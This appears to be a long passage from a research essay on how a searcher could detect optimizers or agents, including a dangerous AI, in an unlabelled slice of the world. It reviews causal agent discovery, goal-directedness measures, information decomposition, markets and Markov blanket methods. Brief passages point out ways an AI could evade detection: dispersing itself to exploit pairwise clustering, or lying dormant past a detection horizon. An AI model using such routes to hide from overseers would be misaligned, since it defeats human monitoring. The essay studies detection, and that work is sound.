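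The test also misses optimizers that do a job once. For example, a carpenter who has delivered a table and gone home won't come back to repair a scratch. The result depends on when the disturbance comes, since a disturbance before step 1 would leave both the controller and the single eruption with 2 bits.

The searcher also has to choose what to disturb. Randomising the controller's own cells would destroy it, so she has to protect whichever region she is testing. But she can't randomise everything else, because a person whose surroundings turned into random matter would die at once. The disturbance has to be mild enough for an optimizer to survive and severe enough to undo its work.

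### Would it act differently?

Changing the effects of a region's actions reveals more than undoing their results. This adaptation test is the basis of Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. In their example, a firm would change its price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, and the water would flow past.

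Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left. It also goes left if the ice gets so bad that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

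Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a partner, called a mechanism variable, which describes the rule that determines it. In the mouse example, the ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the floor and the usual place of the cheese. Pushing the mouse left once changes an ordinary variable, while moving the usual place of the cheese for hundreds of trials, long enough for the mouse to learn, changes a mechanism variable.

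The discovery procedure has three steps:

1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair produces a map of what affects what, including which mechanisms respond to which.
2. Where one mechanism responds to another, cut some of the links and look again. The mouse still responds to the location of the cheese if getting cheese leads to nothing further, so it wants cheese for its own sake. But it stops responding if its choice no longer affects where it goes, so it was responding because of what its choice would achieve.
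3. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism passes both checks, and label what it responds to as a goal. Decisions and goals that these links connect belong to the same agent.

The slippery floor doesn't give the mouse a second goal, because the mouse ignores the ice when its own position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

The second step rules out most volcanoes. A volcano under a thick glacier erupts differently from a bare one, so its behaviour responds to changes in the world. But it would respond in the same way if its ash and lava had no effects. Meteors and bombs fail the test for the same reason. A single virus particle and the program also fail, although an evolving population of viruses might pass and the programmer would.

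The toy controller fails too. If someone rewires it so that goal 1 produces pattern 2, it keeps producing pattern 2. Like the thermostat in the room with the altered heater, it counts as an agent only together with its designers. A better controller would observe the valley and try different signals until pattern 1 appeared.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. The abstract of the published version, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". When the assumptions fail, the procedure can draw the boundaries between agents incorrectly. For example, if a human and a robot share a goal, it merges them into one agent. A learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts how good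 they are counts as two agents in a detailed model but one in a coarser model.

Some natural feedback can also pass the test. Lava hardens and plugs a volcano's vent, which delays the next eruption. Suppose we treat each eruption as one trial and the timing of eruptions as the volcano's "policy". If lava stayed liquid, the volcano would erupt more often, and this difference would disappear if eruptions had no effect on the vent. The procedure would then label the blocked vent as the volcano's goal. The proof avoids such cases by assuming that only real decisions respond in this way, which is a strong assumption for a test meant to detect real decisions.

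### Where the mechanisms come from

Whether the volcano passes depends on whether the timing of its eruptions counts as a policy. Ryan Carey, who has worked on the incentives of AI systems with Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, raised this problem when Kenton and colleagues announced their work online. He wrote that the definition is fine for models already divided into mechanisms and ordinary variables. A physical system isn't divided this way, so someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and which of its causes count as representing the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it.

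Everitt agreed that the method relies on the division, but replied that it follows naturally if the same situation occurs repeatedly. The mouse's choice can vary from trial to trial, so it is an ordinary variable, while the rule that the choices settle into is a mechanism. He credits the decision in the reflex case to evolution, because humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world. Similarly, he credits the thermostat's decision to its designers. He hoped to work out a notion of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of inheriting their agency from whatever made them.

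Repetition works well for the mouse, but it doesn't help much with an unlabelled time slice. A searcher could rerun the slice with altered physics, but nothing in it would remember the earlier runs, so even a very clever agent might not know that its actions now had different effects. She would have to write this information into the agent's memory or let the agent find out during the run. The first requires knowing where the memory is and how it stores beliefs, which is more than she set out to discover. The second blurs the division, because a person can change her policy halfway through a trial after hearing one piece of news.

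Computation is another obstacle. One of the paper's authors, Zachary Kenton, estimated that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at roughly that rate, but the basic procedure also tries every setting of all the other variables for each pair. With 20 two-valued variables, that is about 262,000 settings per pair, and any interesting region of physics has far more than 20 variables. Everitt considers practical algorithms "almost irrelevant" because he values the work mainly for clarifying concepts. That is reasonable for a definition, but anyone searching for agents still needs a practical method.

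### Goals or mechanical rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take an approach that requires no interference. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, while an "agent" does whatever serves some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

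P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ],

where each term averages over many possible goals or rules.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path, while a desire to reach the ground would leave the shape of that path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo looks more like an agent because its goal, like a chess program's, is far shorter to state than its mechanism.

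Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this test, an agent tries to reach one of the balloons, while a device reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move.

| Path | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
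| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions explain the long route badly. Every path must be classified as either an agent's or a device's, so the random path is classified as a device's, though neither explanation fits it well. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another, its path was classified as an agent's only after Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal.

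This method would probably classify meteors, bombs and most volcanoes correctly, since physics predicts their behaviour better than any goal does. But Kenton and colleagues point out that it considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock that perfectly blocks a pipe as an agent. They also point out that when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing its goal is no simpler than describing its behaviour. For example, "it wants pattern 3" is no shorter than "it makes pattern 3", so the method can't classify a toy controller that always does the same thing.

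A deeper difficulty arises if devices can be any computer program, because one such program is a general planner that takes a goal and works out what to do. Any agent is then also a device, and the agent explanation can never score better than the device explanation by more than the penalty for describing the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. But since the agent explanation isn't penalised for its planning, everything might then look like an agent, so they also suggest doubling the penalty for complicated goals. Adjustments like these could easily change the verdict on a borderline system. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective and reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. They also assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

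### Later measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores a decision by how well a goal predicts it. For a given goal, they consider policies that pursue it with varying reliability but are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best-fitting policy predicts the behaviour than random guessing does. On the icy floor, a mouse that always chooses the better side scores 1 bit for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that chooses that side 70% of the time scores 0.12 bits, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

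In the toy world, this produces another tie. The controller scores 2 bits for the goal of matching the pattern to its stored instructions, and the volcano scores 2 bits for matching the ash to its magma. To break the tie, someone has to rule out the volcano's goal as silly.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. Xu and Rivera try more complex environments and also train classifiers to recognise the internal states that go with goal-directed behaviour.

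Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both approaches. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every path is then optimal, so nobody can tell whether the mouse is seeking the black hole or wandering about. They also ask how to tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. To test internal measures, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

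The experiment is weak evidence against looking inside, because many different sets of weights can do the same job, and anyone could have separated the two groups by running the networks on a few examples. The question about cheese is a better objection, but it concerns what the mouse wants, so a searcher who only needs to find the mouse doesn't have to answer it.

### Does the answer depend on the frame?

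Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

Abel and colleagues make the most general form of this argument. They argue that any judgment of agency depends on outside choices, which they call a "reference frame". One of these choices settles what counts as the source of an action. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall. But the method that Kenton and colleagues use to identify sources of action depends on which variables are in the model. If the model leaves out a real decision and includes its effects, the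 method labels the effects as decisions. Another choice settles what counts as adapting. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if adapting means responding to inputs, but not if it means changing the policy. The choice of which goals count also matters, because anything a system does is consistent with a goal that values every outcome at zero.

The searcher can still look for agents by choosing one frame and applying it to every region. If she had to accept every frame, the search would be hopeless, because every rock counts as an agent in some frame. Speed also depends on the frame, but a police officer can still find the fastest car by measuring every car relative to the road. The comparison is imperfect because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues give no such rules for agency and say it is unclear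 how to choose a frame.

A searcher can also vary the frame and see which answers change. In the toy world, the record scores 0 for its effect on the valleys at any distance in time and under any disturbance of them. The volcano that erupts once scores the same as the controller or lower, depending on when the disturbance comes. The adaptation test rejects the volcano, and it also rejects the controller unless the controller's designers count as part of it. So the choice of frame matters a great deal when classifying thermostats and simple controllers, but it doesn't make every location equally good.

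Deciding what counts as an agent also matters less for Armstrong's test than for the others, because his evaluator doesn't have to decide whether anything is the source of its own actions or has a goal. The ranking depends on what the evaluator wants and how coarsely it sees the world, but two searchers who agree on these will get the same ranking from the same slice, even if they disagree about which items are agents. They need a test for agency only to separate agents from things like volcanoes. Since a frozen AI can fail the adaptation test and still be very dangerous, it is better to use that test to label items on the list than to delete them.

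## Markets, trees and other optimizers with no single location

Labelling the items on a list works only if each optimizer is a single item. Every score so far measures how much depends on one region, so it can miss an optimizer that is spread across several regions.

### Copies and halves

Suppose the controller's goal is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The controller stores three copies of the bit and follows the majority. Reading any one copy reveals the goal, so each copy has a knowledge score of 1 bit. But changing one copy doesn't change what the controller does, which is the same problem that backups caused for the measure of causal strength.

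Now suppose that no single place holds the goal. The controller has two random bits in different places, and its goal is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If the first bit is 1, the goal is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because it also depends on the second. Reading either bit alone therefore gives no information about the goal, while reading both gives 1 bit.

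The table gives the scores in bits. For setting, it uses the highest score that any way of choosing the settings could produce.

| How the controller holds its goal | Knowing one part | Knowing all parts | Setting one part | Setting all parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a majority vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or of two random bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The random-setting score doesn't detect either half of the split goal, for the same reason that it doesn't detect a single air molecule, and effective information has the same problem. The one-change score detects each half, because flipping either one flips the goal, but it also detects every molecule in the atmosphere.

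Adding up the scores of the parts doesn't help, because the three copies have a total knowledge score of 3 bits for a goal of 1 bit, and the two halves have a total of 0.

### Redundancy and synergy

Information that several sources each provide is called redundancy, and information that they provide only in combination is called synergy. An older measure of both is interaction information,

I(S; R₁ | R₂) − I(S; R₁),

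where S is the goal and R₁ and R₂ are two sources. For the two halves it is +1 bit, because the first half is informative only to someone who knows the second. For two copies it is −1 bit.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, showed that interaction information is synergy minus redundancy for two sources, so it can be zero even when they have a lot of both. With three sources, it can't reliably distinguish synergy from redundancy. It is +1 when each source is a copy of the same bit, and also when the bit is split so that recovering it takes all three sources.

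Their alternative, partial information decomposition, divides what two sources provide into four parts, none of them negative:

I(S; R₁, R₂) = redundancy + unique to R₁ + unique to R₂ + synergy.

The information from R₁ alone is the redundancy plus the part unique to R₁, and likewise for R₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so somebody has to define one of the parts. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking each possible outcome s, finding which source provides less information about it, and averaging that smaller amount over the outcomes:

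redundancy = Σ p(s) min[ I(S = s; R₁), I(S = s; R₂) ].

For the examples above, this formula correctly gives 1 bit of redundancy for two copies and 1 bit of synergy for two halves. But it fails in the original toy world when S is the pair of patterns in the two valleys. The controller and the volcano each provide 2 bits about every outcome, and the formula compares only the amounts of information, so it gives 2 bits of redundancy. Yet the two sources have no information in common, because one concerns the first valley and the other concerns the second.

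*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the definition doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposes a geometric measure instead. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) describes a decomposition without negative parts as surprisingly difficult even for three sources. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), researchers agree more on some parts of the framework than on others.

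Even without the decomposition, a searcher who scored every combination of 100 regions would have about 10³⁰ to score. The full decomposition is larger still because it also records which combinations share information with each other. It has 4 parts for two regions, 18 for three and more than 5 × 10²² for eight.

Williams and Beer suggest saving work by starting with the largest combinations. If everything on the far side of the Moon, taken together, carries no information about the future, then no part of it does, and the searcher can skip all the parts. She can't rule out a combination by checking its parts separately, because parts that each score zero may together score above zero. But large combinations are also the hardest to score, since a region with just 50 two-valued variables has about 10¹⁵ possible states.

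### Markets with random traders

When frost destroys part of the coffee harvest, the price rises, some people switch to tea, and the remaining coffee goes mostly to those who will pay the most for it. Nobody has to plan this, and most individual traders could have been absent without changing the result much.

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example. Buyers value five units of a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have five units that cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, at a price between 5 and 6. It is then (10 + 8 + 6) − (5 + 3 + 1) = 15. If the buyer who values a unit at 10 instead trades with the seller whose cost is 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, all five trades are profitable, but the total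 gain is only 5.

If each unit belongs to a different trader, four of the ten traders could leave without changing the best result, because they don't trade in it. Losing the buyer at 10 lowers the possible gain to 10, but the market can still achieve the best result for the remaining traders with a price between 4 and 5.

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much intelligence traders need to get near the best result. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers, who knew only their own values or costs. They traded in a continuous double auction, where any buyer can make a bid and any seller can make an offer at any time. When a bid and an offer met or crossed, the two traders exchanged one unit at whichever price came first, and the auction cancelled all other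 bids and offers. Gode and Sunder ran this market under five patterns of supply and demand, with three kinds of trader:

- Graduate business students traded however they liked.
- Unconstrained random traders, which were computer programs, named any whole number from 1 to 200.
- Constrained random traders did the same but could not name a price that would lose them money.

Gode and Sunder measured success by efficiency, the total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. The students and the constrained random traders both came close to 99%, while the unconstrained random traders reached at most about 90%. They concluded that the efficiency came mainly from the auction, not from the traders' motives or intelligence.

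Constrained random traders do well partly because their limits affect the order in which they trade. A buyer who values a unit at 10 and bids at random between 0 and 10 bids 5 on average, while one who values it at 2 bids 1. The auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer, so the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first, and those who don't find a partner can try again.

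Later researchers disputed both the result and its interpretation. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that prices converge in the simulations. The standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 with constrained random traders and 1.70 with people. In a model whose traders learn from past bids and offers, it was 1.74. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, show that even the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand aren't symmetric.

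Gode and Sunder described the constraint against trading at a loss as a budget that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that no market could impose it, because the organisers would have to ask buyers what the goods were worth to them and take any money they had beyond that amount. A trader who refuses to lose money already shows some rationality, and Tubaro reaches much the same conclusion. This seems right, since the experiment shows that a market can be efficient with very little planning but doesn't show that its traders need no rationality at all.

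The auction's rules also matter. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, repeated the simulation with 200 constrained random traders and got an average efficiency of 91%. Efficiency fell to 50% when they stopped cancelling the remaining bids and offers after each trade, because each trader then had only one chance to name a price. Human traders depend on the rules too. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a 1948 experiment in which buyers and sellers met at random and haggled in private. Prices were volatile, and the traders got only a fraction of the possible gains. In 1962 Vernon Smith had people make their bids and offers in public, and prices quickly approached equilibrium.

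*The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) takes the more moderate position that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it. For a searcher, this means the cause of the efficiency lies partly in the rules and partly in each trader's refusal to lose money. If the auction runs on one computer, the rules are located there, and swapping them would change the result. In a street market, everyone carries a copy of the rules in their head, as with the three copies of the goal. The refusal to lose money is spread across the traders in this way in both kinds of market.

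### Is the market an agent?

Wentworth became interested in agency partly by asking what the world's financial markets want. He explains in the AXRP interview that it is very hard to take money from these markets by clever trading. Some theorems seem to imply that any system that can't be exploited this way must maximise a utility function. But economists had already shown that even an ideal market generally has no such function.

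A market's preferences depend on how it reached its current state. Suppose a market has two traders, who hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares between them. One always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other keeps one third of his in Apple and the rest in Google. If they are equally rich, half of the total wealth is in each company, so one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades left her with nearly all the wealth, one Apple share trades for nearly two Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases but would accept different trades.

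*Why Not Subagents?* summarises Wentworth's earlier conclusion that a market of utility maximisers is inexploitable without being a utility maximiser itself. *Why Subagents?* treats such systems as committees that have no preference between some pairs of options. Wentworth considers the difference between being inexploitable and being a utility maximiser important. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, his character complains that alignment researchers don't understand the most basic theory of agents.

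The argument shows that a market needn't have one fixed goal, but not whether a market steers outcomes. An optimizer could push the world toward a narrow set of outcomes even if its preferences within that set depended on its history, as a committee's often do.

*Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, which the software engineer Gunnar Zarncke posted in February 2026, looks at behaviour instead. If a government caps a price, people queue, quality falls and side payments appear. If it bans trade, goods move through intermediaries. If a currency collapses, people exchange goods, favours or foreign money. In each case, a new way of allocating goods replaces the one that stopped working.

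On the other side, a market has no body, no headquarters and no moment of decision. Each participant acts for local reasons that make no reference to the whole. The post proposes four tests that need neither a mind nor a centre:

- Does the thing persist and adapt when its surroundings change?
- Do past interactions affect its future behaviour in a way that no single participant explains?
- Do different interventions produce different, structured responses, and not just general decline?
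- Does it recover after a disruption?

A market does fairly well on all four. Its memory is in inventories, contracts, balance sheets and expectations, so a searcher would have to look in warehouses and records as well as in people. Zarncke still has no confident answer about markets. A commenter replied that market behaviour is only a way of adding up what many individuals do, not a separate thing.

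That reply would also apply to a brain, which adds up what many cells do. A better objection is that a river seems to pass the same tests. It persists for centuries, past floods shape its bed, a dam and a bridge affect it differently, and it usually flows around a landslide. Markets differ from rivers because their participants anticipate the effects of what they do. For example, a smuggler who hears about new guards changes his route before he reaches the border. But this foresight belongs to the participants, so it is weak evidence that the market is a separate agent.

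### Whether a price is a state or a record

Prices are an obvious place to look for a market's goal or memory. In Tubaro's example, someone who knows that the price is between 5 and 6 knows which units should change hands, without knowing any trader's value or cost. The price therefore has a high knowledge score. Whether the price is part of the optimizer or only a record of it depends on what happens when somebody changes the price.

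Gode and Sunder's random traders don't look at the price of the last trade, so falsifying it changes nothing. Falsifying the unmatched bids and offers could change later trades, because the next trader has to meet or beat them. Ladley describes research in which an auction kept up to six such orders instead of one. Prices became less volatile, which he attributes to the stored orders acting as a form of memory.

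Human traders act on the prices they see. If a faulty screen shows double the true price of coffee for a minute, sellers hurry to sell and buyers hold back, but the price soon returns to roughly where it was once the screen works again. Changing a price once therefore has only a short effect. Holding it down permanently has lasting effects, such as the queues that form under a price cap. The price is like the temperature reading in a thermostat, which is part of the feedback loop but isn't the setting. The nearest thing to a setting is all the traders' values and costs taken together, which are spread among the traders and mostly private.

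Price ceilings above the equilibrium price and floors below it affect laboratory markets, although in theory they should make no difference. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, reproduced many of these effects in simulations with random traders. A ceiling prevents sellers from opening with very high offers, which can change the trades that follow. According to Ladley, such controls had no effect on prices when experimenters introduced them after the market had settled. Rejected offers are therefore part of how a market reaches its price, although a list of completed trades omits them.

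### The tree

Markets have separate participants, but some optimizing systems don't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized. Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses a tree as an example. Flint imagines a sealed block of soil and air, 100 metres on each side, with one tree in it. If someone moves the soil, strips the leaves or cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing toward its full size. It can even grow a new trunk after being cut down at the base. The branches may end up arranged differently, but the result is still a full-grown tree, and only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the block's atoms contain one.

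Natural selection produced the tree, but it isn't anywhere in the block, so it can't be the region a searcher is looking for. Flint rejects the tree's DNA as the optimizer for two reasons. DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the roots and leaves that supply it. Nearly every cell also has its own copy, so altering a few copies hardly affects the tree. Changing the shape of all the leaves would require the same change to the DNA throughout the tree.

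The second reason makes the tree a natural version of the goal with three copies. A botanist can read the DNA in one leaf to learn what kind of tree it is and roughly what it will become. Changing that DNA affects at most the leaf, while changing every copy alters how the whole tree grows. A searcher who could change all the copies together would therefore find that the DNA holds the target, but the DNA alone does not make the tree grow.

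The date of the slice also matters, as it did for the engineer and her machine. The tree began as a single fertilised cell, and at that stage changing one molecule of DNA could alter every later copy. An optimizer without a single location today may have had one earlier, so a searcher can sometimes avoid the problem of combinations by looking at an earlier slice. This won't work for a market, which didn't grow from a single starting point.

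### Searching for a boundary

Another way to avoid testing every combination is to let the data suggest which variables belong together. Several methods look for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a region from everything else. If someone knows the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives no further information about the inside:

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

In a cell, for example, the blanket would be roughly the membrane. The outside affects the inside through the blanket's sensory variables, and the inside affects the outside through its active variables. A searcher who found a blanket would therefore have the inputs and outputs that people usually take as given when they define an agent.

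In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (December 2025), Zarncke describes a program that looks for these blankets in a table of unlabelled numbers recorded over time. It works as follows:

1. Discard the variables that hardly change.
2. Calculate the mutual information between pairs of variables, and group those that share the most into a chosen number of clusters.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small leak of ε bits.
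4. If the tests fail, reduce the number of clusters and try again.
5. Label the variables in each successful cluster as sensory, active or internal, and treat everything else as external.

So far he has tried it on simulations of simple machines that share an environment. When the machines competed for resources or otherwise interacted, the program quickly merged them into one agent. It also merged machines that did exactly the same thing, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Unless the recording was very long, it often misclassified variables that rarely changed.

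Merging the solar panels is useful if the searcher wants to treat identical copies of a goal as one thing. Merging machines that interact is more of a problem. Traders interact by trading, so the program would probably report a market as one large agent and miss the individual traders. Zarncke acknowledges that the method can't yet find agents in real data. It requires access to their internal variables, and overlooking a common cause can put the boundaries in the wrong place. He mentions language models as a difficult case, since one model may run on several computers and depend on human operators.

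In *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, Hallgren proposes a faster method. It treats the variables as nodes in a graph and weights the edge between each pair by their mutual information. It then looks for the minimum cut, the division of the graph into two parts that cuts the smallest total edge weight.

A standard algorithm by Stoer and Wagner does this without anyone choosing which points to separate. It starts a group with any one point and keeps adding the point whose links to the group have the greatest total weight. Separating the last point added from the rest gives one candidate cut. The algorithm then merges the last two points added into one, repeats the process until a single point remains, and returns the smallest cut it found. For a thousand variables this takes roughly a billion steps, whereas testing every division would take more than 10³⁰⁰.

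Hallgren illustrates the method with eight variables from a simplified cell, three inside it, two in the membrane and three outside. The values in the paper's table add up to 2.0 bits for a cut between the membrane and the outside, and 2.4 bits for a cut between the interior and the membrane. The paper gives 1.8 and 2.2 because each of its sums leaves out one pair. The cut with the lower total puts the membrane on the cell's side, which is sensible, but this is the only example, and its structure is very clean.

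Contrary to the paper's claim, the minimum cut doesn't generally find the two sides that depend on each other least, because adding up pairs of variables ignores redundancy and synergy. If each side has three copies of the same bit, the nine pairs across the cut add up to 9 bits, though the two sides share only 1. If one side has the two halves of a split goal and the other has the goal itself, the pairs add up to 0 bits, though the sides again share 1. Zarncke's program also groups variables by pairs, so it could easily put the two halves in different clusters. An AI that deliberately dispersed itself could exploit this.

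Finding the minimum cut also tends to give trivial answers. A variable that is pure noise shares no information with anything, so the cut separating it from the rest has a value of zero, the lowest possible. More generally, Wentworth calls the usual measures of how well a network divides into modules "hacky" in the AXRP interview, and says that researchers want to describe how information flows between subsystems but have no good way to quantify it.

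### Moving agents and leaky boundaries

Both methods assign each variable to one side of a boundary, but agents move. The grid cells that make up a glider's edge at step 100 are empty by step 200, so no fixed set of cells can be its blanket. Zarncke suggests using quantities that stay attached to an object as it moves and finding them with machine-learning methods that divide a scene into objects.

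"The temperature of her skin" is such a quantity, since it refers to the same thing wherever a person goes. But somebody has to find the skin before measuring its temperature, so the blanket would confirm a boundary that another method had already found. This could still be useful, because checking a proposed boundary is much easier than finding one, but the machine-learning method would do most of the searching.

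Real boundaries also leak. Heat passes through skin, and gravity passes through everything. Zarncke writes that the only perfect physical blanket is the light cone, the limit that the speed of light places on what can affect what. An agent couldn't learn or act if nothing crossed its boundary, and the sensory and active variables carry the influence it needs. Only influence that bypasses these variables counts as leakage, and the program allows ε bits to account for it.

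The choice of ε partly determines how many agents the program finds. With a strict limit, two people who share a kitchen may count as one agent, because one person's actions still help to predict the other's even after the program has accounted for their blankets. With a loose limit, almost any group of variables counts as an agent. Zarncke proposes choosing ε to minimise the error in predicting the inside of an agent from the outside, but anything with a stable edge can be predicted well. A sealed bottle of water has a better blanket than a person, so a searcher still has to test whether the system inside the blanket is optimizing anything.

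## Optimizers that are dormant, unexpected or disguised

Even an optimizer that sits in one place with a clear boundary can get a low score. The simplest reason is that nobody expects it to be there.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose the eight cells of a valley are normally random, so all 256 patterns are equally likely. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that an optimizer overlooks the valley, in which case it always produces pattern 1. An evaluator who checks for the optimizer can't gain more bits, on average, than she lacks about its presence:

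H(presence) = −0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits.

The exact score is lower still. Before the check, she gives pattern 1 a probability of 0.001 + 0.999/256 = 0.0049. If she finds the optimizer, the probability rises to 1, and she gains log₂(1/0.0049) ≈ 7.7 bits. If she finds nothing, as nearly always happens, she gains about 0.00016 bits. The average is

0.001 × 7.67 + 0.999 × 0.00016 ≈ 0.0078 bits.

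A coin toss that decides whether one other cell is on or off scores 1 bit, about 128 times as much. The unlikely optimizer, like the controller with a famous goal, scores low because the evaluator has very little uncertainty about it.

Differences in stakes can reverse this ranking. Suppose the optimizer would cost her 50,000, and a precaution that stops it costs 100. Without the check, her best choice is to take the risk, with an expected loss of 50. With the check, she buys the precaution only in the 1 case in 1,000 where she needs it, so her expected loss is 0.1. The check is therefore worth 49.9, while knowing the result of the coin toss is worth 0.5 to someone who wins 1 for a correct bet on the cell.

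But this correction has a ceiling. If p is the chance that the optimizer is there, L the loss and c the cost of the precaution, the check is worth

min(pL, c) − pc.

With a loss of 10 million, she would buy the precaution without checking, so the check saves her only 99.9. Raising the loss to 10 billion doesn't increase that saving. High stakes add most to the value of a check when the precaution is too expensive to take without one, which is probably true of most serious measures against a superintelligent AI.

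Armstrong's measure of importance in *Agents detecting agents* avoids the average, because the difference an event makes to the expected value of a goal doesn't depend on how likely the event is. He needs this property because he sets the probability of switching on his hypothetical maximiser close to zero. For the goal of getting pattern 1, the optimizer's importance is 1 − 1/256, or 0.996, whether the chance that it exists is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The drawback is that an evaluator can imagine such an optimizer anywhere, and every one of them would also score 0.996.

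Armstrong's message-sending evaluator, A, has an easier task because it sees the whole slice before choosing what to send. If there is an optimizer, A can report it, and that report is worth 7.7 bits. Otherwise, A can report the coin.

A's copy still has to consider the report possible. If an evaluator initially assigns a 0.1% probability to there being an optimizer, seeing pattern 1 once raises that probability to 20%, and seeing the pattern again after the cells have been random in between raises it to over 98%. An evaluator who started at exactly zero would stay at zero and have to treat every repetition as a coincidence.

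### Optimizers that wait

Every score counts effects only up to some horizon. If a controller has a timer set for 12 years and the searcher looks 10 years ahead, the controller scores 0 on every test of its effects. A longer horizon would catch this controller but miss one whose timer runs past the new horizon.

Other optimizers wait for an event. Suppose the original toy controller, with its four possible goals, acts only if a nearby river floods, and the chance of a flood before the horizon is 1%. The valley is otherwise random. Setting the controller's goal at random then gives only 0.007 bits of information about the valley instead of 2. If the searcher also makes the river flood, the score returns to 2 bits, but she can't tell from the slice that she should try a flood. With 40 conditions that might or might not hold, she would have about a trillion combinations to try. She could give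 each region the highest score it gets under any conditions, but then every volcano that an earthquake could set off would also score highly.

An optimizer may also do nothing because the current state already meets its goal. A caretaker who wants a lake to stay full has no reason to act until someone drains it. Disturbing the lake would reveal her, much as disturbing the valleys revealed the controller that kept rewriting its pattern. But if a disturbance gets no reaction, that rules out only optimizers that had a reason to counter it and were able to.

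Armstrong's expansionist agent, which fills all the space it can reach, doesn't entirely solve this problem. Armstrong argues that it will detect any influential agent "sooner or later". But an agent that hides for a century and then acts has no influence on the expansionist's plans for that century, so anyone relying on the test may learn of the hidden agent too late.

### Satisficers

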